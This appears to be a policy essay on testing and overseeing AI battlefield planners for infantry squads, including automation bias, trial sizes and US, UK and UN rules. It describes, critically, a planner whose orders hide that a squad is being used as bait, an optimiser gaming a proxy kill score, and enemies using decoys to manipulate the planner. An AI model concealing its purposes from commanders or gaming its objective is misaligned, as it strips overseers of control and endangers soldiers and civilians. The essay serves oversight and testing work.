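Anything missing from a score has a weight of zero. If the planner's score for the farm leaves out fatigue, only the extra minutes count against a route over a steep hill. If it leaves out the family in the farmhouse, a firing position in their garden is scored like any other. The designer can add a weight for each of these, or a limit that no plan may break, such as "never fire from an occupied house". Limits suit things a commander would refuse to trade off. But too many limits may rule out every plan, and the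 planner must then report that none exists rather than drop a limit without notice.

A planner that awards points for information can choose to expose soldiers to fire in order to locate the enemy. Suppose finding the machine gun is worth 40 points. An eight-person squad crossing the open field would draw its fire and reveal it nine times in ten, with 0.3 expected casualties. A drone would find it half the time, with no casualties. If the planner subtracts 60 points per expected casualty, the squad scores 36 − 18 = 18 and the drone scores 20, so the planner sends the drone. If it subtracts 50, the squad scores 21 and the planner sends the squad.

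Human commanders have also sent soldiers forward to find an enemy by being shot at, but they know the purpose and have to answer for it. The planner's order might read only "move to the far hedge", and nobody in the chain of command would know that the squad was bait. This gives some support to the concern in the minotaur argument that machines would treat people as mere means. Software can detect these orders by recalculating the score with the value of drawing fire set to zero. If the order changes, a named officer should have to approve the original.

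### Decoys and shared mistakes

An enemy who knows roughly what the planner rewards can change the planner's orders without touching the software. With the casualty weight at 65, the track beats the road by 1.5 points. A plywood decoy vehicle that the squad would see only from the road adds 10 points to that route, so the planner sends the squad down the road and into the machine gun's field of fire. Simulating an enemy that reacts, as *IFPV* does, should help, but the simulated enemy is a guess and may not use decoys. The planner could also choose at random between nearly equal routes, so that an enemy can't predict the order. Without the decoy, this would lower the chosen route's score by at most 1.5 points.

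When many units share the same software, they can coordinate, but a mistake also spreads further and can give them all the same wrong map. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army is paying nine companies to build applications on a common software base for its Next Generation Command and Control system. Soldiers in two divisions already have the software.

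If 20 squads each get one plan a night and 5% of plans are wrong, an average of one squad a night gets a wrong plan. When the errors are independent, three or more squads get wrong plans on about 8% of nights. But if every squad gets the same error, all 20 get wrong plans on 5% of nights, and no neighbouring squad is free to help. The error rate per plan is the same in both cases, so an official also has to ask how the errors cluster.

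An advantage of common software is that twenty squads reporting the same collapsed bridge will expose a bad map faster than one would, and a correction can reach everyone within minutes. The Army could keep most of this benefit by sending each update to a few units first and having some units check the shared map against data from their own drones.

### Points for kills

Under a Ukrainian government scheme that began in 2024, drone units earn points for their strikes and spend them on drones and other equipment. Officials award the points after checking video that the units upload. In spring 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and killing an enemy soldier earned six. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, said that raising the value of a soldier from two points to six had doubled the number killed in a month.

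If a tank was worth 40 points throughout, the change made it worth about seven soldiers instead of 20, and units apparently changed their targets. The figure comes from the government, and some of the increase may have come from units filming and uploading more of what they already did. But the government wanted this kind of response, and could use the points to direct hundreds of crews without giving each an order. Capturing a soldier earned far more than killing one, because Ukraine needed prisoners to exchange.

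The scheme also showed a common problem with proxy objectives. In 2025 the BBC reported complaints that units argued over credit for hits and that some attacked disabled vehicles to collect more points. Shame or a commander may stop a human crew from doing this, but an optimiser with the same score would attack a disabled vehicle whenever that was the easiest way to gain points.

An army that scores leaders on the share of a planner's proposals they accept gives them a reason to accept bad ones. A planner that learns from those acceptances will then treat the bad proposals as good.

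### Obeying an order without its reasons

Suppose the headset displays "Hold at the wall", but the barn ahead looks empty and would give better cover. The squad leader can't see the score, the weights or the other plans, and has a few seconds to decide whether to obey.

The leader may have local information that the planner lacks, but the planner may have the positions of other squads and the timing of mortar fire due to hit the barn in two minutes. Seeing no reason for an order is therefore weak evidence against it, since the reason may lie on the far side of the farm. Finding that the order rests on a false assumption is much stronger evidence. If the planner sends the squad over a footbridge and the leader finds it has collapsed, the squad can't cross there, whatever information the planner has about the rest of the battle.

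A good test of an order is whether it would change if the planner had data on what the leader can see. The planner already has drone data showing that the barn is empty, so the leader should hold at the wall. It has no drone data showing that the bridge is broken, so the leader should report that and wait for a new order. If there's no time to wait, the leader should prefer an action the squad can reverse. The leader must report any refusal at once, because another squad may be crossing open ground, expecting this one to cover it.

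This test catches errors in the planner's estimates but not in its objective. A leader could agree with every fact the planner uses and still be sent across the field because it scores a casualty at 50 points instead of 60. The leader could not detect that from anything visible at the wall. A good record would not reveal it either, since a planner can forecast casualties perfectly and still choose plans with too many.

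Soldiers sometimes have to obey human orders without hearing the reasons. But they usually know who gave the order, and many armies tell subordinates the purpose of a mission so that they can adapt when the facts change. Soldiers should obey a planner in the same way only if a commander has approved its weights and limits beforehand and is accountable for the result. Without that approval, they can still sensibly follow a warning to take cover or an order to make a move that is easy to undo. A human commander should confirm any order that risks lives for an unstated gain before soldiers act on it. A clearly unlawful order is still unlawful when it comes from a planner.

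The designer can make this decision easier by having the planner add a few words to its orders. "Hold at the wall until 19:42, mortars on barn" gives the purpose of the wait and when it ends. "Cross by footbridge, not checked since Tuesday" shows which assumption is most likely to fail. If an enemy might intercept the message, the planner can leave out the reason and give only the condition that cancels the order.

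### Questions for the maker

An official considering a planner could put these questions to the company that makes it:

1. What does the score count, how much is each item worth, and who chose the weights? A language-model planner may have no list of weights. The maker should then run the same problem repeatedly with rising casualty forecasts, and report where the plan changes.
2. How close was the second-best plan, and what change in the casualty weight would have put it first?
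3. Which limits can no plan break, and what does the planner do when every plan breaks one?
4. How many plans does it compare, and do you correct the winning score for that number?
5. Who has judged its plans outside the simulator that produced them? How many plans did they judge, and did they know which ones came from a machine?
6. Can it order soldiers to do something mainly to draw fire, and which officer has to approve that?
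7. What is the cheapest decoy that changes its orders?
8. Which units share its maps, models and updates, and how quickly can you withdraw a mistake from all of them?
9. What does a soldier see besides the order, and what happens to everyone else's plan when that soldier refuses?

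## Testing the team before and after it is fielded

To find out how a tired squad leader will treat a planner's advice, an army has to watch leaders use the planner in scenarios where the testers know the right answer. The developer can explain how the planner scores its plans, but can't know how leaders will respond to its advice.

### Three versions of the same farm

The test should compare the leader alone, the planner alone and the two together. In the first condition, the leader has the radio, the handheld map and the drones' raw video, but no planner. In the second, testers score the planner's proposals as if somebody had carried out every one. In the third, the leader receives the proposals and decides. Each leader should do some scenes with the planner and equally difficult ones without it, in random order, so that practice and fatigue don't favour working with or without the planner.

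The soldier-alone condition is easy to leave out, but soldiers make serious mistakes without any software. A test without that condition can't show whether a planner prevents such mistakes or adds to them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was moving nearby. He authorised them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions, but thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome.

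The testers then plant wrong advice at a known rate. The planted errors should copy mistakes the planner has made, such as labelling a tractor as an armoured vehicle, because absurd errors would be too easy to catch. One wrong proposal in ten is a workable rate, giving each leader ten errors in 100 proposals. Frequent errors can make people more careful, so a smaller group should work at the planner's real error rate.

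Testers should also include scenes in which the two riflemen lie in the ditch and the planner gives no warning, and compare how often leaders find them with and without the planner. Suppose leaders working alone find them 70% of the time. If 84 leaders each do one such scene in each condition, the test has roughly a three in four chance of detecting a fall to 50% with the planner, but it would usually miss a fall to 60%.

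Test conditions have to resemble those of a patrol. The foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021) points out that people operate military equipment in "fatigue, hunger, stress and even fear", and that how usable the equipment is in those conditions will determine success.

| Condition | What the testers change | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
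| Rested | Nothing | A baseline for the other conditions |
| Tired | Leaders start after a night without sleep | Approval of wrong proposals, and confidence in those decisions |
| Moving | Leaders carry full kit over broken ground | Missed threats, and false workload alarms caused by climbing |
| Noisy | Gunfire plays through loudspeakers and the radio is busy | Misheard orders and ignored read-backs |
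| Link cut | The link fails during the approach, leaving old markers on the display | Leaders acting on old markers, and squads unable to finish by hand |

Some soldiers should play an enemy free to use decoys and jamming. The tests don't need live ammunition, since an approved attack on a dummy target counts as a result.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the army will field the planner only if leaders approve fewer than 1% of its wrong attack proposals. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no approvals in 300 independent trials, all with wrong proposals, would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If leaders approve none in 300 such trials, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For other numbers of such trials with no approvals, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

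Trials by the same person aren't independent, because a leader who approves one bad strike without looking will probably approve another. The standard correction is

trials needed = independent trials × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials per leader and r is the correlation between trials by the same leader. With ten trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 300 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 840 trials, from 84 leaders.

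| Wrong proposals per leader | Trials needed | Leaders needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 540 | 108 |
| 10 | 840 | 84 |
| 30 | 2,040 | 68 |

At this correlation, the test needs at least 60 leaders, however many trials each one completes. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, which a pilot test should check. If it is 0.4, the test would need 138 leaders completing ten trials each, or 1,380 trials in total.

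If one proposal in ten is wrong, a test with 840 wrong proposals needs 8,400 proposals in total, or 100 per leader. At ten an hour, each leader would need ten hours. That is a large test for a headset trial, but it would cost little compared with equipping an army.

The 1% limit applies only to the average across conditions. If each leader faces two wrong proposals in each of the five conditions, every condition has 168 trials, equivalent to about 140 independent ones. If there are no failures among tired leaders, the upper limit on their failure rate is then about 2%. Showing a 1% limit for each condition separately would take 180 leaders.

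A test that allows no failures can also reject a good system. If leaders approve only 0.2% of wrong proposals, a fifth of the 1% limit, they still have a 45% chance of approving at least one in 300 independent trials. Allowing up to two failures in 628 trials supports the same limit and would pass that system 87% of the time. The army has to choose the rule before testing starts. A supplier allowed to start again after each failure could pass by luck, since a system whose leaders approve 1% of wrong proposals has about a 40% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure at least once in ten attempts.

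Most teams would probably fail either version. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 8% of trials, which would mean about 24 harmful approvals in 300, and the sonar operators accepted roughly a quarter of wrong cues. A more achievable standard would limit the share of all proposals that end in a wrong strike. If testing shows that at most 3% of the planner's attack proposals are wrong and that leaders approve at most 30% of the wrong ones, then at most 0.9% of proposals lead to a wrong strike. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. The calculation assumes that leaders approve real errors no more often than planted ones. A commander would still have to decide whether nearly one wrong strike per hundred proposals is tolerable, and near a farmhouse it may well not be.

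### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires realistic tests against an enemy that adapts, certified training for operators, and monitoring for changes that call for new tests. Its definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so testers could reasonably count a leader's approval of a wrong strike as a failure. But the directive doesn't mention automation bias or require anyone to measure reliance.

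The directive may not apply to much of the squad's equipment. It excludes unarmed platforms, such as the eight camera drones, and anything else that isn't a weapon system. Under the directive, software that cues or prioritises targets counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon if it belongs to a weapon system. A planner that sends targets straight to a mortar's fire control probably meets that condition, but the same planner may not if it advises a leader through a headset.

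The directive's senior review is the closest it comes to requiring a test of the human-machine team. Before fielding, three senior officials must verify that the interface, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. However, semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

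This text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It also called for standardised methods of testing national security AI. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Pentagon about the risk of compressed testing. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", the kind of advice the 2023 text may not cover. The deadline passed in early September, as Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, but an official should check for one before relying on the 2023 text.

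Congress may go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would create a repository for failures and near misses. The bill gives the Pentagon's operational test office the job of checking that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

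Britain's main policy is JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* lists human centricity, understanding and reliability among the policy's principles, and safety and assurance among its subjects. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, reports that staff who work with AI must have suitable qualifications and experience to understand a system's behaviour and limits. Neither account describes a duty to measure reliance, so a British official should check the directive itself for one and, if there is none, add such a duty to the contract.

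*What is Human in Judgment?* quotes two international texts that address automation bias by name. Under the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train the people who use or approve AI so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A state could satisfy that clause with a classroom course without finding out whether the course changed anyone's decisions.

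The other text comes from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. A May 2025 draft would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting bias involves measurement, but the word "or" would let a state skip detection and offer training as mitigation.

The draft has no legal force yet. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the convention behind the talks failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should bind states (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

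| Text | Status | Testing or measurement | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | US policy for weapon systems | Realistic tests, but no measure of reliance | Certified training for operators |
| JSP 936 | British defence policy | Safety and assurance guidance | Qualified staff who understand a system's limits |
| Political Declaration, clause on automation bias | Voluntary | None | Yes, to mitigate automation bias |
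| UN draft wording, May 2025 | Draft | "Detect" is one of three options | Could count as mitigation |

An army could therefore comply with all four texts without knowing how often its soldiers accept wrong advice.

### Watching the acceptance rate

A fielding test covers only one version of the planner and one group of leaders. To track performance after fielding, the system should log each proposal, what the display showed, what the leader decided and how long it took, and the model version. The leader can later add a word or two explaining an override. Staff should then check a random sample of accepted and rejected proposals against whatever later became known about the targets.

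An acceptance rate near 100% is a warning sign only if the planner makes more mistakes than leaders reject. The smallest possible share of wrong proposals that leaders accepted is

(acceptance rate + error rate − 1) ÷ error rate

If leaders accept 99% of proposals and 5% are wrong, they have accepted at least (0.99 + 0.05 − 1) ÷ 0.05 = 80% of the mistakes, even if every rejection was correct. At 96% acceptance, the minimum falls to 20%. If the planner is wrong only once in 200 proposals, leaders with a 99% acceptance rate could have accepted all of the mistakes or none of them. The army therefore needs to know the error rate in the field. Checking about 460 proposals would estimate a rate near 5% to within two percentage points.

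Every wrong proposal that a leader catches is also a near miss, which the Senate committee's repository would record. If several squads reject markers on farm machinery in the same week, the army can warn the other squads before one approves a strike.

### After each update

An updated planner can make fewer mistakes overall and still be more dangerous for a while. Suppose the old model confused tractors with armoured vehicles, and leaders learned to open the video whenever they saw a marker in a farmyard. The new model recognises tractors but confuses horse trailers on open roads with rocket launchers. Leaders will check the wrong markers until they learn about the trailers.

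After each update, the army can run recorded scenes through both versions, find the proposals that changed, and test leaders on those instead of repeating all 840 trials. If the display or the kind of advice has changed, the army needs to repeat the full test. The US directive requires appropriate testing of changes to a weapon system, as the test office directs, to ensure that they haven't weakened critical safety features. If an autonomous weapon went through senior review, a substantial change to its algorithms can require another review.

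An army can retest only if it knows the model has changed. The White House memorandum instructs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also calls for quickly bringing in the newest models from several suppliers, which will mean more updates to test.

### Keeping the skill to work without it

A leader who plans every route with software may get worse at planning without it, and no one will notice until the link fails. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can lose some of their own ability to do it. It cites a January 2026 Wharton study in which users of language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong.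 These findings concern the use of language models, so they don't show how fast an infantry sergeant would lose the ability to read ground.

An army can measure directly whether leaders are losing their unaided skills. The soldier-alone condition in the fielding test provides a baseline, and each squad can repeat similar scenes without the planner every few months. If leaders used to find 70% of the hidden riflemen unaided and now find 55%, they need more practice without the planner. That practice will have to compete for time with new subjects. *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, 2026) reports that one US cavalry regiment's "new basics" already include operating drones, countering them and using ground robots.

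### Who answers for an override

Suppose the planner proposes a strike and the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the target is a tractor. With the weights used earlier, that is far too much doubt to approve the strike. But if the army investigates only leaders who reject correct advice, rejecting this proposal carries a 70% risk of an inquiry, while approving it carries none. Leaders who respond to that incentive will approve wrong strikes, and the log will record a high acceptance rate.

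The army should therefore judge a leader's decision, whether to accept or refuse advice, by what the leader could see and had time to check. A soldier who refuses advice in good faith and gives a reason shouldn't be punished because the advice turns out to be right. This shouldn't protect a leader who never looked at the proposal, or who refused an order without reporting it and left another squad exposed. The US directive's 2023 text requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care", but it doesn't protect a soldier who rejects a machine's advice.

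An inquiry can use the fielding test to check whether other leaders would have made the same mistake. If 30 of the 84 leaders tested approved a planted strike on a tractor, the officials who fielded the planner with that result share responsibility for a similar strike on patrol. If only one did, the inquiry should look more closely at the leader's own conduct. After the 2009 shooting, Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. An army that wants such prompt reports should not treat every one as an admission of guilt.

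### What forces are known to do

Public evidence that armed forces do this monitoring is thin. In March 2026, Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was keeping users of AI tools sharp or tracking the tools' effects on them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat settings suggested that "maybe that hasn't been put in place" because of the pace of deployment. The official also said that pressure to find targets grows as a conflict goes on. In September, critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

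Suppliers may not be able to fill gaps in testing. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and had no way of knowing how the military was using it. The company learned only afterwards that its tools had helped to plan a raid in Venezuela.

Some monitoring may be secret. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell how many systems have gone through its reviews or what the tests found. The public record on headsets should improve if DOT&E covers Soldier Borne Mission Command in its annual reports, as it has said it will. For armies that want guidance, AutoPractices has published a toolkit for strengthening human agency that covers testing, training,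 use and review.

### Results that should stop a fielding decision

An official should refuse to field the planner, or restrict it to tasks it has passed, if any of these is true:

1. Leaders make more harmful decisions with the planner than without it. Faster decisions don't compensate for this unless the delay itself would cost more lives.
2. The upper limit on wrong strikes is above what the commander will accept, even if the observed rate is below it. Two wrong strikes in 300 independent proposals is an observed rate of 0.7%, but the true rate could be about 2%.
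3. The average passes but one condition fails. If tired leaders approve far more wrong strikes, the army can't field the planner for night patrols.
4. Leaders find clearly fewer unmarked threats with the headset on.
5. Squads can't finish the task, or withdraw safely, after the link fails.
6. The log can't reconstruct what the leader saw before a decision.
7. The maker can change the model without the army's approval.
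8. A wrong strike in the test led to a fix, and nobody has tested the fixed version. Clean trials of the old version don't count towards the new one.
9. The test with soldiers never took place. An army that skips it has no evidence on most of the other points.
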